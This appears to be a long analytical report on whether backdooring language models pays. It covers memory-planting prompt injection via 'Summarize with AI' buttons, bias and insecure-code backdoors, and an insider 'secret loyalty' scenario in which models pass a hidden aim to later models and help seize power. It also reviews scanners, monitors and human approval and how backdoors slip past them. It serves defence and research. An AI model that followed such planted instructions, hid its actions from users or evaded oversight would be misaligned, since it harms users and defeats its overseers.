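A company with something to sell has an easier way to profit from influencing a model. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button opens an AI assistant with a request already filled in, both for a summary and for the assistant to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, and the company hopes the assistant will save this request in those notes.

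Microsoft found more than 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. Free tools could create them, so a company needed no special skill.

The attack resembles a backdoor with a topic as its trigger. It has no effect until the user asks about something the company sells, perhaps weeks later, and then the recommendation looks like the assistant's own opinion. But it does not change the model's weights. The instruction affects only the user who clicked, and that user can delete it from the assistant's memory.

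The companies have also solved the problem of getting paid. A customer who follows the recommendation buys a real product and pays into an ordinary bank account, so the company doesn't need a money mule or a buyer for stolen data. Whether the practice is lawful may depend on the country and on what the company tells visitors.

Because the method costs so little, it can pay even if it hardly ever works. Suppose that 10,000 people click a company's button, the assistant saves the instruction for half of them, 2% of those later ask about a relevant product, and 5% of that group buy something because of the recommendation. If the company makes $50 on each sale, it earns

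10,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 × $50 = $250

All the numbers are invented, and the result is small. But it takes only a few minutes to add the instruction to a button that the company wanted on its page anyway. Planting the same preference in a model's weights would require access to its training data, and the experiments with broad biases needed a large share of that data. The planted preference would reach every user of the model instead of only those who clicked, which could justify spending much more if the company has a very large market.

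Microsoft found that companies have attempted this, but did not show that it increases their sales. The buttons also leave evidence, because the instruction names the company that benefits. A well-known brand would have more to lose from being caught than a small one.

Still, 31 companies tried it, which suggests that businesses will manipulate AI systems when the method is easy and the revenue comes through their normal sales. If assistants stop saving such instructions, some of those companies may look for another method, though a marketing department is more likely to publish favourable web pages than to poison a training set.

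### Why there is no record of profitable backdoors

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone profiting from a backdoor trained into a language model's weights. Such cases may still exist, and the IARPA programme's similar finding could cover only what had become public.

There are two obvious explanations for the lack of recorded cases. Criminals may avoid trained-in backdoors because they aren't profitable, or they may be profiting from them undetected.

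A simple calculation helps to separate these. Suppose that *n* profitable campaigns have taken place, and that each independently has a chance *d* of becoming public as a trained-in backdoor. The chance that none has become public is

(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If *d* is 10%, there is a 59% chance that five campaigns would all stay secret, but only a 0.5% chance that 50 would. If *d* is 1%, the chance that all 50 would stay secret is 61%. A lack of known cases is therefore good evidence against a large criminal trade, unless *d* is very low, but poor evidence against a handful of successful attacks.

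#### How likely is discovery?

The incidents on Hugging Face suggest that *d* could be quite low. Automatic scans failed to recognise the mining scripts, the fake model without weights and the poisoned templates, even though all of them were in readable text. Nobody can find a trained-in backdoor by reading a model's several billion numbers, and scanners for such backdoors are less reliable on large models. Luck also played a part in detection. Antipov says that researchers found the first wave of mining repositories through backup files the attacker had accidentally left in a test account.

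A payload has to do something in the world to earn money, and this is often easier to notice than the backdoor itself. A company may see an agent sending files to an unknown address, or a bank may see a strange transfer, just as somebody apparently noticed nine servers mining cryptocurrency. The harm then becomes known, at least to the victim, but tracing it to the model's weights is harder. An investigator who finds that an agent leaked a password will probably suspect prompt injection or malware first, and a security hole in generated code looks like the many that models produce by mistake.

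So *d* depends on the crime. It should be highest for a campaign with thousands of victims, because their reports would all lead back to the same model. It should be lowest for an attacker who uses a backdoor once, against one company, and takes something the company does not miss.

#### What criminals chose when they had the choice

The Malspark cases are better evidence for the view that trained-in backdoors are not worthwhile for attackers. Mir2k and timdedid had already got people to download their models, which is the difficult part for any attacker who releases one. Either could have fine-tuned a backdoor into the weights for a small sum. Both used altered templates instead, and Mir2k relied on users to run a command in plain view.

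This argument is based only on criminals who were caught, which makes detectable methods seem more popular than they are. Researchers found these attackers because of the methods they used. If another account had uploaded a model with a trained-in backdoor on the same day, Düzgün's scan would have counted it as clean.

The timing of attacks gives some evidence that is less affected by this. Düzgün notes that the company Pillar Security demonstrated hidden instructions in chat templates in July 2025. Criminals were using them on Hugging Face 16 months later. Researchers have been publishing backdoors in language models for much longer, and *Sleeper Agents*, which attracted a lot of attention, appeared in January 2024. If trained-in backdoors were as useful to criminals as altered templates, some clumsy attempts should probably have come to light by now, because early users of a method make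 mistakes, as the agent that stole its own keys did. The study of underground forums found no guides or services for such attacks, although it could have missed gangs and spies who keep their methods secret.

Criminals would avoid trained-in backdoors if they lost money, but also if they made a smaller profit than a fake game cheat for the same effort, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which is true. If backdoors are profitable but second-best, criminals may turn to them once platforms start checking templates and blocking the scripts that come with models. Better defences against other attacks will not make backdoors attractive if they lose money because triggers and monetisation are so difficult.

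The most likely reason for the lack of recorded attacks by criminals who want many victims is that easier methods earn more. Their attacks would be the hardest to keep secret, and they have plenty of alternatives that work. For an attacker with one valuable target and no need to sell anything, the lack of recorded attacks is very weak evidence either way.

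## States, model suppliers and insiders

Criminals have to turn what they steal into money, but an intelligence service that wants a rival's plans only has to read them, and a saboteur may only want to stop a factory. Neither has to find a buyer, which removes one of the worst obstacles to profiting from a backdoor. They still have to plant the backdoor, get somebody to use the model and supply the trigger.

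### When the gain is not money

For a criminal, an attempt is worth making if

*p* × *m* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the payload runs as intended, *m* is the chance of turning the result into money, *V* is the amount and *C* is the cost of the attempt. For a state, *m* drops out:

*p* × *W* > *C*

*W* is what the result is worth to the state, up to the cost of getting the same result another way. If hackers could reliably steal the same documents for $500,000, an agency shouldn't value a backdoor at more than that, however important the documents are.

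States can also afford to fail more often. In the earlier invented example, each attempt cost $10,000 and had about a 3% chance of success. A hundred independent attempts would cost $1 million, which is little for a state, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.96875¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

The state may need only one success. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since the same mistake could spoil all of them. Each attempt also gives the target another chance to discover the campaign.

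What else has to go right depends on what the attacker wants.

| Gain | What the payload has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Get information out to the attacker | The company blocks or records the transfer |
| Sabotage | Make something fail at a useful moment | The trigger arrives too early, too late or never |
| Influence | Tilt the answers that many people read | Readers notice the bias or ignore it |

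Sabotage is the least demanding in one respect, because nothing has to come back to the attacker.

### Suppliers whose models people already use

A company with a popular model trains it itself and attracts customers through price and quality, so it doesn't need to poison the web or trick strangers into downloading an altered copy. Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed that a supplier could even recover a customer's private training questions.

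What it risks is its market. If *e* is the chance that somebody exposes the backdoor and convincingly blames the supplier, and *L* is what the supplier would then lose, the condition becomes

*p* × *W* > *C* + *e* × *L*

Suppose the supplier's foreign business is worth $5 billion and *e* is 2% (both figures are invented). The expected loss is $100 million, and the cost of training the backdoor is trivial by comparison. Few secrets are worth that much to a software company, but a government might value some that highly. If it ordered the supplier to plant a backdoor, the government would get the secrets and the supplier's shareholders would bear the loss.

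Releasing the weights makes exposure more likely, because anyone can keep a copy and examine it years later with better tools. The supplier also may not know who is using the model, so it needs a trigger that identifies the target, such as the software project in Mada's Linux kernel experiment. A supplier that runs the model on its own servers has neither problem. It already receives the customer's queries and could temporarily switch one customer to a different model, so it has much less use for a backdoor.

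### A builder that plants a bias

Most research on backdoors treats the company that builds the model as the victim. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, instead studied a builder that plants a backdoor to sway public opinion. A builder can poison as much of its own data as it likes, so they tested poisoning rates from 5% to 100%. Their builder fine-tunes an existing model and publishes the result, which is much easier than training one from scratch.

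They ran more than 1,000 evaluations, mainly on a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. They tried to make the model more positive or more negative about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Some backdoors were triggered by particular words and others by the topic itself. A separate model rated the negativity of the answers from 0 (none) to 1 (extreme). The original model scored 0.13.

| Trigger | Average score when the aim was praise | Average score when the aim was criticism |
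|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 0.11 to 0.12 | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| The topic, best method | 0.11 | 0.37 to 0.48 |
| The topic, other methods | 0.13 to 0.15 | 0.21 to 0.29 |

The best method trained the model on answers written by GPT-4, a stronger model, and left its score on a general knowledge test unchanged at 46%. Another attack reached 0.61 on Biden but cut the test score to 21%, which is worse than guessing.

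Praise was much harder to plant. The model was already fairly positive about all three topics, and Das and colleagues found that negative training answers were closer to what it would have written anyway. This evidence suggests that a builder is more likely to succeed at smearing a rival than at advertising itself. But Draganov and colleagues planted a hidden positive bias by other means, so the difficulty may depend on the method.

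The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors. Retraining the suspect model left the best attack about as strong as before and made the model worse at the knowledge test. Comparing its output with that of a clean model worked better but roughly doubled the computing needed. The clean model was the same Llama model before the attack. A customer who got the only available version from the attacker would have to use a less similar clean model.

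The study measured the tone of the answers, not whether readers changed their minds, so it leaves *W* unknown. Anyone can find this kind of bias by asking the model about the topic, but it is much harder to find out whether the builder intended it.

### Insecure code and the problem of intent

A test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, illustrates the difficulty. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the security company gave the model 50 programming tasks. It combined each task with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Taiwan, and sent every combination five times, for a total of

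50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 requests

The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks, so they should not have affected the code. Another model rated the security of each answer, and in a sample of 85, its ratings matched a human's on whether the code was vulnerable 91% of the time. CrowdStrike ran the model's weights directly, which ruled out any filter on DeepSeek's service as the cause.

With no description added, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the description said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%, an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. With 250 requests per description, that is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the normal rate.

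Testing 121 descriptions would produce about six apparently significant results by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The pattern is harder to attribute to chance, though, because mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, were each associated with significantly less secure code. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its written reasoning.

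CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. The model could then have learned to associate certain groups with bad things in general, and so have written insecure code when their names appeared. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. If this explanation is right, the names trigger harmful behaviour, but it isn't a backdoor because no attacker planted it.

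The effect would also make a poor weapon. Earlier, invented figures for code review and release gave a planted flaw about a 1 in 520 chance of earning money. A state that could use every flaw it located would do five times better, at about 1 in 104. But if only 8.2 requests in 100 produce an extra flaw, the state gets one usable flaw from about

104 ÷ 0.082 ≈ 1,270 requests

and they would all have to come from customers it cares about.

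#### What a suspicious result can prove

How far should a result like this raise anyone's suspicion? Bayes's theorem gives

odds of a planted backdoor after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if somebody planted it ÷ chance of the result by accident)

Suppose an investigator initially puts the chance of a planted backdoor at 1 in 50, or odds of 1 to 49. If political training often has side effects like these, the result might be only twice as likely with a backdoor as without one, which would raise the odds to 2 to 49, or about a 4% chance. A model that inserted the same working flaw every time it saw one company's name would be far stronger evidence, because that rarely happens by accident.

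This helps an attacker who wants to deny responsibility. A backdoor that looks like a common side effect lowers *e*, the chance that anyone blames the supplier, but it probably also lowers *p*, because a backdoor that works every time looks deliberate. Criminals have little reason to accept that trade, but a state might, since being caught could harm it far more than missing a few opportunities.

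The same uncertainty makes it easy to accuse an innocent company, which cannot prove that its weights contain no backdoor. VentureBeat wrote of the CrowdStrike results that DeepSeek "is weaponizing Chinese regulatory compliance", which implies a purpose that CrowdStrike did not find. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington research institute, presented the results as a sign of growing threats from "adversarial influence and cyber espionage", although the test involved no spying.

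#### Later tests of Chinese models

Two newer tests found similar differences. In May 2026 the US defence contractor Booz Allen ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, *What’s in America’s Code?* (2026), found that three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government. The increase was 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and 20% or less for the other two. Booz Allen recommends banning such models from government work, but acknowledges that it has no proof anyone introduced the flaws on purpose.

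Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, wrote the most secure code of all five models. If there was a general order for Chinese developers to sabotage American code, Kimi's developer seems not to have followed it. The article also notes that Booz Allen sells evaluations of AI systems.

The other test gives more direct evidence about the cause. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*, Luria (2026) reports that Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce a hackable application for a US defence contractor than for a Chinese one. Luria's company, Hirundo, then removed the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and the gap disappeared. On ten other tasks, the altered model built working applications as often as the original.

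One would expect this result if the insecure code were a side effect of political training. It doesn't rule out a planted backdoor, because a backdoor that relied on the same political associations might have disappeared with them. Hirundo also sells the treatment it was testing.

### Dependence on Chinese models

In November 2026, the chairmen of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). They compared the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace the equipment.

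There is good evidence that companies depend on Chinese models, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading model hub over the previous year. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models in an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees that replacing a model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

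None of the report's five main findings alleges that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor, and much of the evidence concerns other dangers. The report also has a classified annex.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Downloads, companies' own accounts, replacement times | American companies depend on Chinese models |
| Less secure code when a request mentions sensitive topics | Some models behave differently, for an unknown reason |
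| Copying of American models' outputs | How Chinese developers caught up |
| Removal of a powerful model's safeguards for about $4,400 | Whoever downloads the model can misuse it |

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) that six companies trained their models on answers taken from American models. If that is true, the companies are willing to break other firms' rules, but a company can do that and still sell its customers a model without a backdoor.

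The investigation focused on the models' origin, data and training, possible copying, and how companies acquire them, more than on backdoors, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairmen's recommendations, which partly reflect this focus, include a standard for recording where models come from and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

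Dependence on a supplier's model makes deployment, usually the least certain step in an attack, close to certain, and slow replacement would give a backdoor more time to work. But dependence also gives the supplier more to lose. Airbnb runs its models on infrastructure in the United States, so a payload that stole data would still have to get the data out past Airbnb's own controls.

### Propaganda sites and chatbots

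A state can also try to influence other companies' models by publishing text on the web. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites, republishes pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. It publishes millions of articles a year but has few human readers, which led researchers to suspect that the articles were meant for chatbots. This would be data poisoning, or poisoning of the documents that chatbots retrieve, but not a backdoor, since the aim is for every user to get the network's version without a trigger.

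Researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated them in about 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, got much lower figures from four chatbots. Of 416 answers, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites.

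The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard picked stories that the network was known to promote, and some of its questions assumed the story was true or asked for an article based on it. Alyukov and colleagues found that the chatbots mostly cited the network when reputable sources had written little on the subject. They attributed this to a lack of better material rather than successful manipulation of the models. Newer versions have since replaced the chatbots tested in both studies, so today's rates could be higher or lower.

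Neither study shows that the network changed any model's weights. A chatbot that searches the web can find one of the network's articles and repeat it, as chatbots did with the BBC journalist's invented blog post. Changing the weights is harder, though a network that owns its sites avoids some of the losses that Graf and colleagues estimate for comments on other people's pages. Even a 5% error rate could be worthwhile for a state that already produces the propaganda for other purposes, because letting chatbots find it adds almost no cost.

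### Insiders and secret loyalties

An employee of an AI company may be able to plant a backdoor without poisoning web data or attracting users, because the company will deploy the model itself. The largest proposed payoff from such an attack is control of the company's future models. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation calls a rough note, describes how this might happen. The attacker could be an insider, a foreign power with skilled hackers, an AI system with aims of its own, or some combination of these.

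The note's main concerns are three attacks. In the first, the model always pursues a secret loyalty, which is a hidden aim of advancing some person's interests. This attack has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor. In the second, the loyalty appears only after the model reads a password. In the third, a password switches off the model's safeguards so that an insider can use it to help plant a loyalty in later models.

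With a password, the attack would go roughly as follows.

1. The attacker poisons the training data, and the loyalty survives training and testing.
2. The company uses the model to do most of its own AI research.
3. An insider puts the password where some copies of the model will read it, such as the company's code.
4. Those copies pass it on to others.
5. The copies secretly give the next generation of models the same loyalty.
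6. Those models eventually help the attacker to seize power.

This avoids two of the problems that limit other backdoors, because the insider has to deliver the trigger only once and one success could spread to every later model. The insider also doesn't have to sell anything.

This threat depends on some large assumptions. Forethought believes that such attacks become potentially catastrophic only when AI systems are as good as human experts at AI research. The model must also understand its situation well enough to pursue a vague aim through many unfamiliar tasks. That behavior is far more complicated to plant than gibberish or an extra line of code, and in the experiments on small agents, even a simple harmful action was difficult to plant through pretraining. Forethought's note proposes experiments on loyalties but does not report any.

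The loyalty would also have to survive each new round of training. Later training tends to weaken a backdoor when it covers the behaviour the backdoor affects, and a company that uses its models for research will presumably train them heavily on research. A loyal model might tamper with that training, but it would have to do so repeatedly without anyone noticing. Passing a password between copies also leaves text that somebody could find.

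The note itself includes a strong objection, which is that poisoning may take more effort than other attacks. Forethought suspects that AI companies currently do not reliably prevent someone from swapping a widely used model for another. If so, the easiest attack is to fine-tune a disloyal model and put it in place of the real one, and an insider with enough access to do that would have little reason to poison the training data. Forethought also guesses that tests of a model's behaviour could probably catch a secret loyalty today, and thinks it more likely than not that companies will keep tamper-proof records of all their training data by the time the danger is serious.

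These objections make the attack less likely, but the possible harm is so great that even a small chance of it could still justify work on prevention. An insider, though, might not find the attack worthwhile, since they would risk prison. If anyone discovered that the model was loyal to a named person, the discovery would also cast suspicion on that person, although an enemy could have planted the loyalty to frame them.

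## How detection and restricted permissions lower the return

An attacker pays for a backdoor before it earns anything, and then has to recover the cost before somebody finds it. A defender can therefore make backdoors a bad investment without catching all of them. Suppose that a scan keeps the model out of use with chance *s*. Otherwise the backdoor earns *g* a week, and each week there is a chance *h* that somebody finds it and withdraws the model. If planting costs *C*, the attacker makes a profit on average only when

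(1 − *s*) × *g* ÷ *h* > *C*

In an invented example, a backdoor costs $10,000, earns $500 a week and has a 2% chance of being discovered each week. With no scan, it earns $25,000 on average. That average would fall to $10,000, leaving no profit, if a scan caught 60% of such models, if the weekly chance of discovery were 5%, or if limits on the model's permissions reduced the income to $200 a week. All three changes together would cut it to $1,600.

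| Defence | Link it weakens | Effect on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a model before use | Deployment | Raises *s* |
| Records of where models and data came from | Planting and deployment | Raises *s*, and speeds up withdrawal |
| Further training on clean data | Survival | Lowers *g* |
| Narrow permissions, human confirmation, code review | Action | Lowers *g* |
| Monitoring what the model does | Action and value | Lowers *g* and raises *h* |

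### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-tested scanner for open-weight models, which comes from Microsoft. The scanner relies on two signs of a backdoor. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and will repeat them, trigger included, when given the right prompt. Also, when the input contains a trigger, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the input, and the model's output becomes much more predictable.

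The scanner collects 510 outputs from the suspect model and picks out recurring text fragments. It ranks the fragments by how strongly they produce the second sign, then adds the top ten to ordinary requests and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models whose payload was a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six whose payload was vulnerable code, which is closer to what a criminal would want. It raised no false alarms.

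Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have a 1 in 18 chance of clearing all 13. The false-alarm rate matters most to a model hub. If 30 of Hugging Face's 3.27 million public repositories had a trained-in backdoor, a scanner that caught 88% of them and flagged 1% of clean models would find about 26 backdoors among more than 32,000 false alarms. A company checking one model before adopting it can investigate any alarm.

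The scanner needs the model's files, so a company that rents access to a model cannot use it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the payload is a fixed response, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. The tests covered only fixed trigger phrases, and a trigger based on a topic or writing style might leave no recurring fragment to find. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond more narrowly. Memorisation may not occur in every backdoored model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of it in a backdoor of their own.

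### Damage that gives a crude backdoor away

A defender can sometimes reject a backdoored model without finding the trigger, because planting the backdoor has damaged the model. For *ToxScreen* (July 2026), Hughes, Xing and colleagues built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The payloads made models comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, answer in a negative tone, or criticise one famous person.

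Many of the models trained to comply with harmful requests became easy to jailbreak in general. One with 8 billion parameters answered harmful requests 53% of the time when a typical random token was added. Two of the larger models complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests with nothing added. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful answers. Scores on a test of truthfulness changed by −7.5 to +10 percentage points, while scores on three other standard tests hardly changed.

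A company that runs ordinary safety tests would probably reject such a model, and the attacker would lose the whole investment. But this protection fails for people who download "uncensored" models, whom criminals already target. They want the model to comply with everything, so they would not see the damage as a fault.

Not every backdoor noticeably lowers a model's benchmark scores. In *SilentCall*, the larger of two agents learned to steal login credentials, yet its average score across 18 benchmarks stayed within 0.6 points of the original model's. Tests of truthfulness, bias and safety could not reliably distinguish the backdoored agents from clean ones that had received the same fine-tuning.

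Finding the trigger was harder than noticing the damage, even though the defender in *ToxScreen* has the weights and knows what the attacker wants. In a post that accompanies the paper, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compare three methods. Two repeatedly adjust an input to make the model misbehave. These methods found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. The third measures whether a token cuts the model's refusals off from the weights that normally produce them, which a trigger seems to do more sharply than a jailbreak. It recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

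The paper also tests a simpler method, which tries about 24,000 tokens on about 150 requests each and ranks the tokens by how often the model misbehaves. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, but the researchers had added it to the list themselves. A real defender who tried only single tokens would miss any trigger that needs a whole phrase, and even that search requires 3.6 million answers per model.

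### Whether the defender must know the attacker's aim

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. They say every model already contains a huge number of harmless conditional behaviours, such as replying in Spanish when asked to, so a search for any hidden condition would mostly find harmless ones. They add that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know what to look for can't detect it before then.

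A backdoor that leaves no trace in a model's ordinary answers may still leave one in its weights or internal activity, so the second reason is overstated. Three methods from 2026 look for such traces without requiring prior knowledge of the attacker's aim.

In November, Khilar identified triggers from the weights of fine-tuned models without running the suspect model. The method compares the suspect's weights with those of the original model to find which token the changes affect most. It also needs about five clean models fine-tuned from the same original, because all fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the method's top candidate from the whole vocabulary was part of the real trigger. The models were small, with under 500 million parameters, and were trained on one artificial task. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it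 during training without reducing attack success or clean accuracy.

Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tune a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary requests. The clean model imitates it well except on requests related to the hidden behaviour, which it never learned. The researchers rank 518 groups of requests by how much the two models' activity differs. In one test, the trigger was a user's obsession with a series of novels, and ordinary questions about the novels stood out even though they did not set off the backdoor. The ranking did better than chance on all eight backdoored models. It helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary request resembles one. The researchers trained only one backdoor to evade the method, and it became unreliable, with its payload running on at most 48% of triggered inputs.

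In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (June 2026), Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues found that quite different backdoors use some of the same internal features. They studied six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. In one model, five features recurred across backdoors with different triggers and payloads. Suppressing one of the five cut the success of an unrelated backdoor by 96%, and amplifying another with no trigger present produced a payload on 89% of inputs.

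They then trained a detector on a single known backdoor and applied it unchanged to others, where it scored between 0.60 and 0.81 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). That is too weak to block requests automatically in a busy service. The detector also recognises triggered inputs rather than backdoored models, so it can raise an alarm only after a trigger arrives. The shared features worked less well for some refusal backdoors and for backdoors written directly into the weights. In the *LLM Forensics* (2026) experiments, the features that detected a trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour.

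| Method | What the defender needs | Does it need the aim? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | Not to find candidates | 41 of 47 backdoored models caught |
| Hughes, Xing and colleagues, best of three | The weights | Yes | Trigger recovered 42% of the time |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Internal activity, a clean original, a trained autoencoder and one known backdoor | No | Scores of 0.60 to 0.81 |
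| Haselhorst and colleagues | Internal activity, a clean public model and a fine-tuning run | Not to produce the ranking | Better than chance on all eight |
| Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned models | No | Part of the trigger found in 14 of 14 small models |

A defender can find something strange in a model without knowing the attacker's aim, but needs some idea of what harm would look like to act on it. Microsoft's scanner found candidate triggers without information about the payload, but to decide whether a model had the code backdoor, the researchers checked the model's output with a tool that looks for vulnerable code. Haselhorst and colleagues' method produces a ranking, and a person still has to judge whether the odd behaviour is malicious.

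Knowing what a backdoor is meant to do may not be enough to find its trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers from a known payload, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) likewise found that methods based on a model's internal activity detect simple triggers well but work less well when the trigger depends on context.

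Most companies can easily guess roughly what an attacker wants. A thief wants money, files or passwords, and a company can guard those without knowing anything about the backdoor's trigger.

### Limiting what the model can do

A backdoor in an agent makes money only if the agent has permission to do something valuable. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attacker's text reaches 1,000 agents. A backdoor works on 60% of them and costs $10,000 to plant, while an injected instruction works on 50% and costs almost nothing. If each success is worth $200, the backdoor earns a profit of $110,000 and the injected instruction earns about $100,000. If the agents' owners restrict permissions so that a success is worth $10, the backdoor loses $4,000, while the injected instruction still earns about $5,000.

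| Value of each success | Profit from the backdoor | Profit from the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $110,000 | $100,000 |
| $10 | −$4,000 | $5,000 |

The same limits reduce the harm from both attacks, because an agent cannot send anyone a file it has no access to. The company doesn't need to know whether the model's weights or a document it read caused the attempt. But the backdoor becomes unprofitable first, because the attacker has to recover the $10,000 already spent. Injection remains slightly profitable, so narrowing permissions should push criminals towards the cheaper attack before it deters them altogether.

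A coding agent could work in an isolated environment with a key that gives access to only one project and expires within hours. In the earlier example of a backdoored coding agent, if four in five of the 315 machines held nothing worth stealing, the attacker's income would fall from $31,500 to $6,300.

#### Asking a person

Some agents need dangerous permissions to be useful. An assistant that pays bills must be able to move money, but its owner can require a person to approve any payment to a new recipient. Under that rule, the bank transfers in the voice-trigger experiment would have gone through only if someone had approved a $5,000 payment to a stranger.

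Requiring users to approve an agent's actions works only while they pay attention. *SilentCall* describes how users check each action at first, then switch to automatic approval when the agent keeps getting things right. Its backdoored agents also made their malicious request alongside the legitimate one at least 95% of the time, so a person skimming the list could easily approve both. The agents' replies to the user almost never mentioned the theft. Systems should therefore ask for approval only for a few consequential actions, and show the user the action itself rather than the agent's description of it.

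Software can check the rest. *SilentCall* tests a monitor that needs no access to the model. A small classifier labels each command by how dangerous it looks, and a language model reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justifies the commands in the most dangerous category. The monitor caught every malicious command in a test of 10,007 and added about half a second per command. It wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands, which would mean about nine false alarms a day for an agent that runs 500 commands daily. All the malicious commands carried the same payload, so the perfect score shows that the monitor is consistent but is little evidence of how well it would catch other kinds of theft.

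#### Code review and records of origin

Code review similarly keeps a model's suggestions from reaching customers until something else has checked them. An AI reviewer as good as those tested in October 2026 would remove most of the attacker's return on a planted flaw, but review comes too late to stop a coding agent that steals passwords as it works.

Records of where a model came from make it harder for an attacker to get an altered copy into use. A company can compare the file it downloaded with the original developer's release and reject any that differ. But *SilentCall* points out that other people quickly repackage new models in compressed formats, which many users run. Whoever compresses a model has the same opportunity to add a backdoor as the original publisher, and comparing files won't reveal it because a compressed file never matches the original exactly. A company can avoid this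 risk by compressing the original release itself.

If a developer records which contractor supplied each training example, a contractor who poisons the data risks losing the business and perhaps being prosecuted. A company that also records where it uses a model can remove it everywhere on the day somebody reports a backdoor. These records don't protect against a backdoor that the original developer planted, because the backdoored file matches the official release.

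### When the answer is the payload

Limiting the actions a model can take does not help when the attacker only wants it to give a certain answer. A chatbot can recommend a product or disparage a politician just by answering questions, which requires no special permission.

This kind of backdoor is also hard to find. In *ToxScreen*, the models that criticised a famous person did so when that person came up, without any special word in the request, so searching the vocabulary for a trigger word is useless. The most successful version at each model size gave negative answers in 55% to 100% of such cases. Asking the model about the right person would expose the bias immediately, but the defender has to guess who that is.

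A company can compare the model's answers with those of a model from an unrelated supplier, and it can keep a chatbot from giving advice on subjects where bias would do serious harm. Neither measure is as dependable as denying an agent access to a bank account. Restricting permissions is also less dependable against harmful actions that are part of an agent's normal work, such as paying a false invoice from an approved supplier.

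### One backdoor, many victims

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that compromising one widely used model can affect many users, which favours the attacker. But every additional victim is also another chance of discovery. If each victim independently has a 1% chance of tracing the harm to the model, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

for *N* victims. That is about 10% for ten victims, 63% for 100 and more than 99.99% for 1,000.

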